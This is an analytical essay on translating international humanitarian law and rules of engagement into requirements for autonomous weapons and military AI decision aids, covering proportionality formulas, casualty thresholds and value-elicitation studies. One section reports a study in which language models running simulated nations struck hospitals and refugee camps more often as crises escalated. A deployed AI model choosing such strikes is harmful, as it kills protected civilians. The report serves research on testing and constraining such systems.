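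Defenders of autonomy can reply that few machines need to follow the whole law. The checkpoint vehicle that stops at a line needs one distance, one kind of authorisation and a few exceptions. An underwater mine-hunter that never meets a civilian may need even less. When the task and setting are narrow, people can do the difficult reasoning beforehand and give the machine only the result. Schieman allows for this, since he doubts that learned systems will be adequate "for all but the narrowest of tasks".

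The reply is largely right, and it explains why air defence became automated so early. Its weakness is that designers can narrow a system's task but cannot control what the system encounters. Patriot's task in Iraq was about as narrow as military tasks get, yet the system failed when a friendly jet matched its criteria for a missile.

Schieman has some sympathy for another objection, that a machine needn't understand the law as long as its behaviour complies with it. But he replies that a system trained only on examples of lawful conduct would never learn that attacking civilians is always illegal. At best it would learn something close to that, and because its workings are opaque, nobody could be sure which cases it had got wrong. He adds that such systems cope with cases similar to their training data but struggle with new ones.

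Large language models weaken several steps of this argument. Schieman wrote when ChatGPT was new, and used it as his example of a system that picks up patterns without explicit rules. But a force can now give a language model its ROE in writing, as in the checkpoint planner, so the system can have explicit rules. Current models also follow instructions they have never seen before across a wide range of tasks, so the charge of brittleness is much weaker than it was. They handle the exceptions to "don't hit people" fluently, and they can identify conflicts between an order and a treaty. Schieman himself expected that new abilities might emerge as models grew.

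His worry about opacity still applies. A model given a ban may still treat it as one consideration among several, and its explanation of an action doesn't prove that the rule caused the action. Testing can put an upper bound on how often this happens, as the 300 approaches did for the stop line, but it can't turn a learned tendency into a categorical prohibition.

Better interpretation doesn't make up for missing evidence. Ramos describes a child crouched by a road who could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. A language model can list the same four possibilities and suggest what to ask over a loudspeaker. But if the child doesn't answer and the video fits all four, the model can't determine which is true.

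## Proportionality and acceptable civilian harm as numbers

If civilians are near a target, an attack must be proportionate even when the force is certain that the target is hostile. Proportionality depends on the harm that "may be expected" (Gillard, 2018, *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*), not on the outcome.

Software can apply the proportionality test only if someone expresses civilian harm and military advantage as quantities it can compare. The designers of the ethical governor did this with a necessity table whose entries they invented. Later researchers wrote the legal tests as formulas, and for years the US military gave its commanders a number for acceptable civilian harm.

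### Harm judgements in the targeting cycle

Armed forces plan attacks in a repeating series of steps, which they call the targeting cycle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which sets out US targeting doctrine, divides it into six phases. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, worked out which legal tests belong to which part of a very similar cycle:

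| Phase | What happens | Legal tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives | The commander sets aims and priorities | None, but the aims determine how much advantage a target offers |
| 2. Target development | Staff identify possible targets | Distinction, and the choice of the less harmful of two similarly useful targets |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Staff match weapons and methods to targets | Proportionality, minimising harm, and bans on particular weapons |
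| 4 and 5. Decision and execution | The commander assigns forces, and units plan and carry out the attack | Repeats of the earlier tests, warnings to civilians where feasible, and cancellation if an assumption fails |
| 6. Assessment | Staff examine the results | Investigating and punishing violations, which requires records |

Most of the weighing happens in phases 2 and 3, often well before anyone fires, so a planning tool that never controls a weapon can shape the proportionality judgement more than the missile does. Kwik and colleagues designed their model with this in mind. A decision aid might only sort targets and estimate damage, and a smart missile might only run the proportionality test.

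An early judgement can also go out of date. If staff approve a strike on Monday because a warehouse is empty at night, and families move in on Wednesday, the reason for the approval no longer holds. The law requires the attacker to cancel once this becomes known. A planning tool should therefore be required to record the assumptions behind each harm estimate and list the changes that would make a new estimate necessary.

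### Three formulas and two targets

The 2022 model gives each possible attack a number for incidental harm (IH) and one for military advantage (MA). An "attack" here means a combination of target, weapon and method of delivery. The proportionality test compares the ratio of the two with a threshold p:

IH / MA ≤ p: legal. Otherwise: illegal.

The minimisation rule then selects the attack with the lowest IH / MA. A further rule covers the choice between targets. Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I says that when a commander can choose between several objectives "for obtaining a similar military advantage", he or she must choose the one whose attack should endanger civilians least. For any two attacks x and y, the paper prints this as:

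if MA(x) ≈ MA(y) and IH(x) < IH(y), select x; else select y.

Suppose option A scores 10 for advantage and 4 for harm, and option B scores 20 for advantage and 6 for harm. The harm scores are not numbers of deaths. The ratio of harm to advantage is 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B.

| Threshold p | A (ratio 0.4) | B (ratio 0.3) | Minimisation rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Passes | Passes | B |
| 0.35 | Fails | Passes | B |
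| 0.25 | Fails | Fails | B, but B is illegal |

At p = 0.35, only the more harmful of the two attacks is legal. This fits the proportionality rule, under which a greater advantage can justify greater harm.

The result at p = 0.5 is harder to defend. Both attacks are proportionate, yet a rule meant to minimise harm picks the more harmful one. The legal duty is to take all feasible precautions to avoid civilian harm and in any event to minimise it. Kwik and colleagues explain that a commander need not give up too much advantage to do so. If A and B are two ways of attacking the same target, the commander may therefore be entitled to choose B. But the formula turns that permission into a requirement, as the governor's convoy rule does. Only the attack with the lowest ratio passes the minimisation test, and the system discards any attack that fails a test, so a commander who would accept half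 the advantage to spare civilians will not find A on the list.

If A and B are different targets, the minimisation duty does not apply, because it concerns the means and methods of an attack. The target-choice rule covers different targets, but only if they offer a similar advantage. An advantage of 20 is hardly similar to one of 10, so Article 57(3) leaves the commander free to choose. The printed "else" branch removes that choice by selecting y whenever the condition fails. Here the condition fails whether A or B is x, so the order in which the program lists the targets decides which one the force attacks. A faithful version would return no answer when the advantages differ.

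The minimisation test can also wrongly rule out an attack by comparing it with one that fails another test. Suppose that option C, with an advantage of 4 and a harm of 1, is added to the list, and that the commander has set a minimum advantage of 8. C has the lowest ratio, 0.25, so it alone passes the minimisation test, but it fails the commander's minimum. A and B meet that minimum but have already failed the minimisation test, so the system finds no lawful attack that meets the commander's goals. This is false, since B would have passed every test if C had not been on the list. Applying the minimisation test last, only to attacks that pass the others, fixes this.

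The attempt still has value despite these faults. The rules are specific enough that anyone can find the faults by trying two or three numbers, which is impossible with the phrase "due regard for civilians".

### The 2023 revision

Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, removed the "else" branch. A target now fails only if another target offers equal advantage and less danger to civilians. This rule is much closer to the treaty, but it requires "equal" advantage where the treaty has "similar", and two estimates of advantage will almost never be exactly equal. If one target scores 10.0 and another 10.1, both pass, even if attacking one would do 50 times as much harm to civilians as attacking the other. Someone therefore has to choose a tolerance for the requirement.

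The revised proportionality test has a worse problem. It replaces harm with a score called Civ, for the welfare of civilians, which falls as harm rises. An attack passes if

MA ≤ p × Civ.

The paper describes Civ as inversely proportional to harm. If Civ = 1/IH, the test becomes MA × IH ≤ p. With p at 100, an attack with an advantage of 10 and a harm of 4 scores 40 and passes. If the advantage rises to 30 and the harm stays at 4, the attack scores 120 and fails. The greater advantage makes the attack illegal, which is the reverse of the rule. This is probably a slip, since the minimisation formula beside it treats advantage correctly, but an engineer who implemented the test as written would build a system that approved attacks with little military advantage and blocked those with a lot.

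A tester could catch this without knowing the right value of p. Raising the advantage while harm stays fixed must never make a legal attack illegal, and raising the harm while advantage stays fixed must never make an illegal attack legal. These two checks follow directly from the legal wording and are about as close as proportionality comes to an ordinary testable requirement.

### Where the scores come from

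The first half of the model uses learned systems, such as neural networks, to list the available attacks, predict their results and score them. The second half uses explicit rules to apply the legal tests. Kwik and colleagues reason that lawyers and investigators must be able to inspect the tests, but that the law is less strict about how a commander makes the estimates, which commentators describe as qualitative and subjective.

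To produce the scores, human annotators would give each of many possible attack results one number for advantage and another for its effect on civilians. A regression program would learn from these labels to score unlabelled results. (Whose labels should count is a question about values that cannot be settled by collecting more training data.) The system would then multiply the score of each result by its probability and add up the products to get an expected score for each attack.

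With this arrangement, an investigator can check the easy part, that 4 divided by 10 is less than 0.5, but can't see why the advantage was scored as 10 and not 5. A score of 5 would have made the attack fail the test. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that the key difficulty is evaluating harm and advantage, not balancing them, and call this evaluation the most controversial element of their approach. They leave open whether a commander or the system should supply the scores.

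It would help to separate two questions that the first half combines: how many people an attack will kill, and how bad those deaths are compared with the enemy's loss of a bridge. The first is a matter of fact, and a force can check its predictions against what happened, so a requirement can set an error rate for them. The second is a value judgement. No later observation will show that an annotator scored it wrongly, so a requirement can only specify who gave the labels and how far they agreed.

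Expected scores also don't show how the harm is distributed. An attack with an expected harm of 4 could be certain to kill four people, or it could have a 4% chance of killing 100. The 2023 model lets the designer ignore outcomes below a chosen probability. With a cut-off of 5%, the second attack would have an expected harm of zero and pass the test at any value of p.

An American strike in Mosul in March 2017 was much like this. The target was two snipers on the second floor of a building. The bomb killed them, but it also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. According to Defense Daily, the officer who approved the strike didn't know civilians were inside, and the investigating general concluded that the officer would not have approved it if he had known. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The strike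 would also have passed a formula given the same information, with a very low ratio.

### No common scale and no value of p

The main objection to this approach is that the law provides no unit for comparing a dead civilian with a captured hill, and no value for p. In the Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision-support systems on legal assessments* (2023), the legal scholar Taylor Woodcock concludes that current systems can't make the contextual, value-based judgements that proportionality requires. The Hague think tank HCSS (2025) warns that such tools may reduce the assessment to a calculation and push aside legal and ethical reasoning. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* adds that the duty to take precautions comes first. A planner who starts with the ratio may never consider waiting until the street is empty.

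The problem is practical as well as philosophical, because changing the scale can change which attack the system selects. Suppose the annotators had used a scale for advantage that started at 20 instead of 0, so that A scored 30 and B scored 40. The ratios would be 4/30 = 0.13 and 6/40 = 0.15, and the minimisation rule would now select A, even though the attacks were the same. A ratio is only meaningful if zero on each scale means "none at all", and it isn't obvious what an attack with exactly no military advantage looks like, or that one scoring 20 offers twice as much as one scoring 10. The threshold also depends on the labels. If a new contractor retrained the system on harm scores twice as high, a p of 0.5 would become twice as strict without anyone changing it.

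The reply is that commanders already make these comparisons, since otherwise they could never lawfully attack anything near civilians. Zurek and colleagues point out that every commander would rather cause five civilian deaths than ten. They concede that other cases are less clear, such as whether it is worse to destroy a museum full of art or a hotel with guests in it. The legal test in such cases is what a reasonable attacker would have decided in the circumstances. Two reasonable commanders may reach different conclusions about the same hotel, and neither has to explain how much weight they gave each civilian.

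This is a good answer to the claim that harm and advantage can't be compared at all, but a poor defence of a single p. If reasonable commanders can disagree, the law allows a range of answers, and picking one threshold within that range is a policy choice. A design more faithful to the law would have two thresholds. Below the lower one, the software would report no proportionality concern. Above the upper one, it would advise against the attack. Between them, it would give the commander the estimates without a verdict. With thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5, both A and B would be left to the commander. Somebody would still have to choose the two numbers, and the scales would remain arbitrary, but the software's output would no longer imply more precision than the law has.

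*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* argues that using AI in this way changes the law of targeting by making its indeterminate parts mechanical and objective. That seems plausible for p. A commander's questionable judgement affects one attack, but a number in a widely used planning tool would settle the question the same way every time, and staff might come to treat that number as the definition of proportionality.

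### The non-combatant casualty value

Under earlier US doctrine, the non-combatant casualty value (NCV), or cut-off value, was the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander had to ask a higher authority to approve a strike. That authority could be the regional commander, the defense secretary or the president, depending on the case.

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel who ran the Predator drone cell at the time, traces it to the first night of the war in Afghanistan. On 7 October 2001 a drone found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, getting into a car. Gersten told Defense Daily that a military lawyer in Florida refused to allow the shot because four people nearby might have been civilians. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. Omar drove off, and US forces never caught him. Some months later Central Command held a conference to settle on numbers in advance.

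The limit varied widely. It was 30 for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, cites research that puts it at 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008. It was zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. The limit also depended on the target. Gersten recalls 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. Doctrine had thus produced something like the governor's necessity table, with values that were used in practice.

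An NCV determines who may approve an attack, not whether the attack is proportionate. If the limit is 15, a strike that would kill 12 civilians to destroy one parked truck is within the local commander's authority but very likely illegal. A strike that would kill 20 to stop a missile aimed at a crowded city needs higher approval and may well be lawful. The NCV also counts only deaths, while the legal test includes injuries and damage to civilian property and requires weighing all of this harm against the military advantage. A requirement that a planning tool "shall send any strike with more than 15 expected civilian deaths to the regional commander" is therefore clear and testable, but requiring the tool to "mark strikes with 15 or fewer expected deaths as proportionate" would be a legal error.

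People confused the two from the start. According to Gersten, the number was meant to be something that "the lawyers could be told to stand down on". Referral didn't always add a second judgement either. Gersten says he sometimes woke the head of Central Command, General Lloyd Austin, to ask for a limit of 15, and Austin always told him to do what he thought best. Software that routed those requests correctly would have passed its test even though Austin was leaving the decision to Gersten.

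The Pentagon dropped NCVs in 2018, and a spokesman told Defense Daily that they had been neither effective nor useful. David Deptula, a retired general, thinks that a limit of zero went far beyond what the law requires and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch values the number because it forces people to discuss civilians before an operation begins. Chris Woods of Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, says that harm falls when the limit is low. This is plausible, but a headquarters that sets a low limit probably takes other precautions too, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the limit.

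Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist, says the military seldom checked its predicted deaths against actual ones. When he worked on targets in Iraq in 2003, the population figures came from old censuses. Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data* reports that studies in 2010 and 2018 both called for comparing predicted and actual deaths. The Pentagon's spokesman answered that casualties have too many causes for anyone to isolate how well one estimation tool works. If that is right, nobody can verify a machine-learned predictor of civilian harm either, and a contract that required a given accuracy would be unenforceable.

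Analysts still estimate collateral damage. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) covers five levels of analysis, from an initial check to a casualty estimate, under an instruction from July 2024. The syllabus doesn't mention NCVs, but the ROE for a particular operation could still include a numerical limit. The five-day course covers automated estimation only after the exams, in a lesson that isn't tested.

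The Pentagon has cut back the office best placed to compare estimates with outcomes. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that its civilian protection centre shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025 and scrapped a database of civilian harm records. The centre was also developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments, and a developer would need those records to test how well such an assistant worked. The legal test of proportionality is the same at every rank, but Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration lowered the rank required to authorise lethal force.

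### Language models in a simulated war

Drinkall borrowed the idea of the NCV to measure how language models choose targets. He tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, which are now well behind the best models. In each simulation, six fictional nations, all run by the same model, react to a surprise attack over 14 turns. Each nation may take up to three actions per turn from a menu of 30, which includes peace talks, sanctions and 15 kinds of strike. Five of the strikes hit military targets, five hit dual-use sites such as power stations and ports, and five hit civilians, for instance in a hospital or a refugee camp. He ran 30 simulations with each model, ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

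The four measures were the average number of civilian strikes per simulation, the average number of dual-use strikes, the average expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, and the average of the worst strike in each simulation.

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
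| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Llama 3.1 also had the highest average and worst-case harm. Its difference from Gemini 2.5 in civilian strikes is statistically reliable, but the differences in dual-use strikes are not. Results varied little by region. Behaviour got worse as the crisis went on. The share of simulations with a civilian strike on any given turn rose from 2.5% in the first four turns to 25.3% in the last five. A test that asked each model a single question would have missed this change, which matters because planning tools are likely to work through long exchanges.

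Six nations with three actions each over 14 turns have up to 252 actions, so even Llama 3.1 used little more than 1% of them against civilian targets. Half the options on the menu were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. The published prompts included an instruction to treat decisions as if real lives were at stake, but none to obey the law of war or any ROE. The results therefore show the models' default behaviour, not how well they follow rules. A force could take the civilian strikes off the menu, since attacking a hospital full of patients is prohibited and requires no proportionality assessment.

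The harm figures are weaker. For each type of target, Drinkall averaged the three deadliest events he could clearly identify in a conflict database. The three figures for hospitals are 60, 100 and 471, so a single event raises the average to 210. The value for a refugee camp is 86 in the main text but 64 in the appendix. Drinkall presents the values only as a way to compare models, and they can support little more than that.

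The benchmark also has no score for military advantage. A strike on a power station carries ten expected deaths whether the station supplies an air defence network or a suburb, so the results can't show whether any model made a proportionate choice. The newer ARMOR 2025 benchmark can't show this either, because it consists of questions and doesn't follow models' choices through a crisis. To test proportionality, a benchmark would need pairs of scenarios that differ in one respect, such as the same railway station with and without a trainload of tanks, or at midnight and at rush hour. A model would fail at any value of p if it weren't more likely to attack when the tanks were there, or less likely to attack at rush hour.

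## Value elicitation and what it adds to existing rules

Value elicitation means finding out from people, by interview, survey, workshop or judged examples, what they consider important and how they trade one thing off against another. It makes explicit the judgements people make when they have no rule to apply. For example, Kwik and colleagues' proportionality model would have annotators score a dead civilian against a destroyed bridge, which they can do only by relying on their own values.

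Value elicitation differs from interpreting a rule. When an engineer asks whether "beyond the perimeter" refers to the platform or the runner, whoever wrote the rule can settle the question. When the engineer asks the guards how long it is fair to film someone who has left the area, there is no text to interpret, and two guards can disagree without either being mistaken.

A commander who sets a threshold for a mission isn't eliciting values either. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes mission command, which many Western armed forces endorse, as leaders stating their intent, setting the risk threshold and leaving subordinates to choose the means. If the commander accepts one breach in 100 approaches, the unit has to work to that figure because the commander chose it. The same figure given to a researcher by 200 officers would be evidence of what officers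 accept, but no unit would have to follow it.

In the standard method of training a language model on preferences, people compare the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, call these comparisons a relatively coarse signal. The preferences end up spread through the model's weights, where no legal adviser can read them. Value elicitation, by contrast, should produce a written finding that people can dispute.

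### The case for not asking

There is a good case for skipping value elicitation, because ROE already contain value judgements. When headquarters in the Sanremo example kept its task force out of Bravo's waters, somebody had weighed smuggling against diplomacy and had to answer for the result. A requirement that faithfully translates such a rule inherits the authority of whoever issued it. A designer who then asks a panel about its values learns nothing that he or she is entitled to use, and may be tempted to replace a lawful order with the panel's preferences. Verdiesen and Dignum (2022) explain in *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment* that their earlier framework for overseeing autonomous drones also took its norms from existing Dutch rules, such as ROE, and left out value elicitation.

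The first premise, that ROE express settled values, holds for whatever the rules address, so nobody should poll sailors about Bravo's waters. But ROE leave many choices open. When the rules permit two actions and the machine can take only one, the "deny unless allowed" default doesn't determine which to choose. Conflicts between rules raise a similar difficulty. An authority approved both the rule about guarding the post and the rule about leaving it when the link fails, but perhaps nobody ranked them. SLEEC tools can detect that conflict but can't determine which rule matters more.

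The second premise, that a faithful requirement inherits the rule's authority, fails wherever the requirement contains something that the rule doesn't. For example, the perimeter rule doesn't include the figure of 99 successful stops in 100 approaches, so that figure doesn't inherit the rule's authority.

Some of the people affected also had no part in making the rules. A commander answers to a minister and the minister answers to voters, but a driver at a foreign checkpoint has no vote in that country. Good ROE protect the driver, but they still rest on what the drafters imagined he would fear, object to or do when a machine shouts at him.

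Someone who opposes using surveys can accept all this and still argue that the chain of command should fill the gaps. The Sanremo procedure already lets a commander who lacks a rule request one. Headquarters knows the mission and, unlike a survey respondent, is accountable for its decision.

This seems right about who should decide, but headquarters can only settle questions that reach it, and the engineer who wrote "99" may not have realised that the number raised one. Designers also choose sensors and default behaviours years before anyone appoints the commander whose mission those choices will affect. Elicitation can raise the questions early and show headquarters how experienced people would answer them and where they disagree, though headquarters is free to decide otherwise.

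### Surveys and panels

Value-sensitive design is the best-known method for building values into technology. It combines a conceptual investigation (who uses the technology, whom it affects and which values are at stake), an empirical one (what those people think) and a technical one (which features support or obstruct the values). Verdiesen (2020), in *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons*, applied the method while a major in the Dutch army and concentrated on the empirical part because few people had done that part.

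The 239 respondents in her main experiment were soldiers and civilians who worked for the Dutch defence ministry. Each read one of three scenarios, about a drone under human control, an autonomous weapon, or an autonomous weapon that could plan and set its own goals. Respondents had more trust and confidence in the human-operated drone and supported its actions more. They thought it showed more respect for human dignity, and the autonomous weapons made them more anxious. They rated the actions as equally fair. *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum, 2019) reports the same pattern for anxiety and dignity in a separate sample of civilians.

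The actions and outcomes were the same in every scenario, so the gap on dignity reflects respondents' reactions to who, or what, had made the decision. Engineers therefore cannot close it by changing what the machine does to its target. Only a requirement that reserves the decision for a person could meet this concern. The samples were small, though, and 32 more people completed the plain autonomous-weapon scenario than the human-operated one. Verdiesen suspects that some respondents who had expected a survey on autonomous weapons dropped out when they got a scenario about an ordinary drone.

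A survey records opinions as people walk in with them. Verdiesen and Dignum wanted to see what happens when people discuss their values first. They invited 33 experts on autonomous weapons from the military, government, research, industry and a campaigning organisation. Fourteen took part, in two online sessions, and 12 gave usable answers. In their scenario, an armed autonomous aircraft protects soldiers who are clearing a road of bombs, and it detects movement behind a rock 300 metres away. The experts ranked six options from most to least acceptable, discussed the values at stake, and ranked them again:

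| What the system does when it sees weapons aimed at the soldiers | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Warns the soldiers and does nothing else | 1 | 1 |
| Asks permission to attack | 2 | 2 |
| Identifies three opponents by face with 99% confidence, then asks permission | 3 | 3 |
| Attacks without asking | 4 | 5 |
| Identifies three opponents by face with 99% confidence, then attacks without asking | 5 | 4 |
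| None of the options is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

Only one pair of options changed places, and most of the experts said they hadn't meant to change their order. Verdiesen and Dignum suggest that the discussion may have influenced people unconsciously. But the study had 12 people and no comparison group that ranked the options twice without a discussion, so the swap could just as well be noise.

The experts' comments are more useful than their votes. A specialist in computer vision thought 99% confidence too uncertain to rely on, while military participants without that background took the same figure as a sign of reliability. If both had approved the same requirement, their votes would have hidden this disagreement. The military participants also judged the options in terms of ROE and hostile intent, so asking soldiers for their values partly reproduces the rules they trained on. The list of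 values produced a similar result. The panel picked out proportionality and accountability, among others, and complained that distinction, necessity and precaution were missing. Most of those are already legal duties. This supports starting from the rules, at least when the panel is made up of specialists.

People can endorse every value when they don't have to choose between them. In *Autonomous military systems beyond human control*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues (2024) asked 1,980 Australians to choose improvements to an autonomous minesweeping submarine and a drone that drops bombs, with a budget that covered about a quarter of the features on offer.

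By default, the submarine detonated a mine by itself if the detection was 99% certain. Among participants, 31% added no human control, 61% required permission below 99% certainty, 6% required permission every time, and 1% required both permission every time and hourly monitoring. For the drone, 40% bought video recordings of the bombings, 39% an emergency communication system, and 32% spare battery power. Only 28% bought human-assisted decision making. Participants often explained that a mistake deep under water would endanger few people, while the drone would drop bombs where people live.

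Before the design tasks, 33% of participants said they didn't support developing autonomous technologies that detect and strike targets. But three-quarters of these opponents would drop their objection if the machines did it better than humans. They were setting a performance requirement, which a tester can check, but a yes-or-no poll would have counted them as rejecting autonomy.

The researchers had offered the recordings mainly to provide accountability, but the written explanations showed that many participants wanted them to establish what the bomb had hit or to improve the drone. These purposes lead to different requirements. Investigators need footage that nobody can alter and that the force keeps for years, while engineers need detailed images soon after the flight. A designer who saw only the 40% figure would have to guess which requirements to meet.

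The budget also limits what we can infer from the percentages. A participant who didn't buy human-assisted decision making may have valued it highly but found it too expensive compared with a battery. And if law or policy requires human approval of a strike, the exercise shouldn't offer that approval as an optional purchase, regardless of how many participants choose it.

### Goals, conflicts and a negotiation

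Survey percentages still have to be turned into requirements. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso et al., 2026) describes a method that goes from elicitation to requirements. Engineers elicit goals from the people involved, model them, check them for conflicts and negotiate a solution. The paper's example is a network of body sensors that checks a patient's vital signs for emergencies and has to adapt when the patient changes what it may monitor.

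The model holds what the system is for (monitoring vital signs), how it should adapt (applying a new consent setting) and which values it must respect. Each value goal has a record that names its source, the principle behind it and an observable stand-in. For the goal on consent, the principle is autonomy, the stand-in is the patient's consent, and the sources are medical ethics and data-protection law. The record also contains a plain definition, that the system shall monitor only the vital signs that the patient has authorised, and a formula:

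for every sensor s: (consent is full ∧ s is not authorised) ⇒ the system does not monitor s

The formula doesn't match the definition. It applies only if the patient has given full consent, so on its own it wouldn't cover patients who had agreed to partial monitoring, who need the restriction most. People's stated values can therefore be mistranslated in the same way as ROE.

Software then turned the goals into SLEEC rules and found a conflict. If a patient switches to partial monitoring while the system is tracking vital signs outdoors, one rule requires the tracking to continue and another forbids it. Two requirements engineering experts met with the system's engineer to resolve this. The engineer explained that switching off the sensors would compromise the system. They agreed to anonymise the data and change how the network transmits it, and removed the rule that restricted outdoor tracking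 after a change of consent.

When a patient withdrew consent to some monitoring, three technical people decided that the sensors would keep running. Their solution may be the best one available, but no patient or doctor took part in the session, and the person whose autonomy the goal was meant to protect might have preferred to take the sensors off. The study was a preliminary test of feasibility. It shows that the method can find a conflict of values and trace it to its sources, but also how easily a technical constraint can override a person's wishes when only engineers take part. A defence contractor's team could just as easily conclude that a checkpoint camera has to keep filming because the navigation software needs the pictures.

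### Measuring how trusted people choose

People don't always know their own priorities, and what they tell an interviewer may differ from what they do. DARPA's In the Moment programme therefore studies the choices people make. DARPA (2022) started from the observation that two seasoned leaders may decide the same case differently when there is no single right answer. The programme tries to measure what distinguishes such people and to build software that decides as a particular trusted person would. Its test domain is medical triage, the sorting of casualties by priority.

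Hu and colleagues wrote 62 triage scenarios for this purpose. Each tests one of six attributes, which the team took from earlier research and from interviews with triage experts:

| Attribute | Scenarios | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | 3 | Sticks to the rule even when that wastes time or effort |
| Fairness | 6 | Treats people alike, whatever their group, status or past |
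| Risk aversion | 8 | Prefers a safer option to one with a higher expected result |
| Continuing care | 12 | Stays with the current patient |
| Moral desert | 12 | Favours the patient who behaved better |
| Utilitarianism | 21 | Tries to save the most people |

The researchers described an attribute to a language model in its prompt, asked it to decide as someone high or low on that attribute would, and counted how often it picked the matching answer. They also asked each question ten times, five with the "high" description and five with the "low" one, and counted answers given under the opposite of the target description as votes against those answers. The best model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, matched about half the time without a description. With both techniques, it reached 83% for high targets and 86% for low ones. Current models are far more capable. The labels were meant to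 be obvious, so the test shows that a model can follow a description of a person's values but reveals very little about whether those values are good. The method can also make a model decide unfairly on request, and in this test it was slightly more reliable for low targets than for high ones.

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a later study in the programme, McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested the idea on people. They recruited 75 military participants, mostly combat medics, and analysed data from 64. They measured how far each person favoured patients who were not to blame for the situation, favoured their own unit, protected themselves, and searched for new casualties rather than staying with current ones. They then showed participants triage decisions from software with a similar profile, software with an opposed profile, and a baseline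 version. When participants had to choose which decision-maker to delegate to, they preferred the similar software to the baseline 85% of the time.

The correlation with trust ratings was much weaker, at about 0.23, so similarity accounted for roughly 5% of the variation (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The trust measure also has a problem. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines the trust the programme seeks as willingness to delegate hard decisions. A medic who favours his own unit will gladly delegate to software that favours it too, but software that is acceptable to the medic may still be unlawful.

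Under a second programme, ASIMOV, DARPA (2024) awarded seven contracts to develop measures of how ethically difficult a use of autonomy is and how ready a system is for it. The call for proposals asks for a "systematic decomposition of ethical autonomy values". In *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, Keller says the results should help military leaders much as technology readiness levels do. He also lists the US military's five principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Breaking down principles that a government has already adopted is closer to derivation than to elicitation. But the list doesn't rank the principles, so deciding how much reliability to give up for a more equitable system still requires a value judgement.

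### Two casualties and one drone

Suppose that a medic has two wounded soldiers and a drone that can carry one of them at a time. One casualty belongs to the medic's own unit. The other is a captured enemy. The mission's ROE permit medical flights in the area and don't mention priority. With invented figures:

| | Captured enemy | Own soldier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival if flown first | 90% | 40% |
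| Chance of survival if flown second | 50% | 10% |
| Gain from going first | 40 points | 30 points |

The requirements derived from the ROE cover the drone's permitted airspace, altitude limits and duty to report. The ROE permit it to fly to either casualty, so they can't determine which to fly to first. They would determine the order if one casualty lay across a closed border.

The other defence norms contribute more. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order in which a force treats the wounded, and it protects the enemy's wounded as well as one's own. It refers to treatment, not transport, but a force could hardly defend treating casualties impartially and then flying out its own first. A designer can derive from this a testable requirement that if a tester swaps the two casualties' uniforms without changing the medical data, the drone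 must still recommend the casualty with the same injuries. The software should therefore not receive nationality, unit or rank as inputs when it prioritises casualties. Blame for the fighting is not a medical reason either, so the law excludes two of the attributes that McVay and colleagues measured, however many medics hold them.

Medical doctrine narrows the choice further. Lee, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system*, describe a British project in which a drone finds casualties on the battlefield, reads their vital signs and helps a medic set priorities. They write that clinical need and the question of who should benefit guide triage. The drone may inform the medic, but the medic decides who is evacuated first.

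In this case need and benefit point in opposite directions. The medic's comrade is in more danger, with a 90% chance of dying if he waits. The enemy soldier gains more from going first. Flying him first gives an expected 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 survivors, against 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 the other way round. A simple way to combine the two considerations is to give each casualty a score

gain + w × (chance of dying if flown second),

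where w is the weight on need. The enemy soldier scores 40 + 50w and the comrade 30 + 90w, so the comrade goes first if w is greater than 0.25. Neither the ROE, the Convention nor the phrase "clinical need" contains a value for w. The medical facts aren't firm either. If both chances of survival on the first flight were five points lower for the enemy soldier and five points higher for the comrade, each would gain 35 points, and any weight on need at all would send the comrade first.

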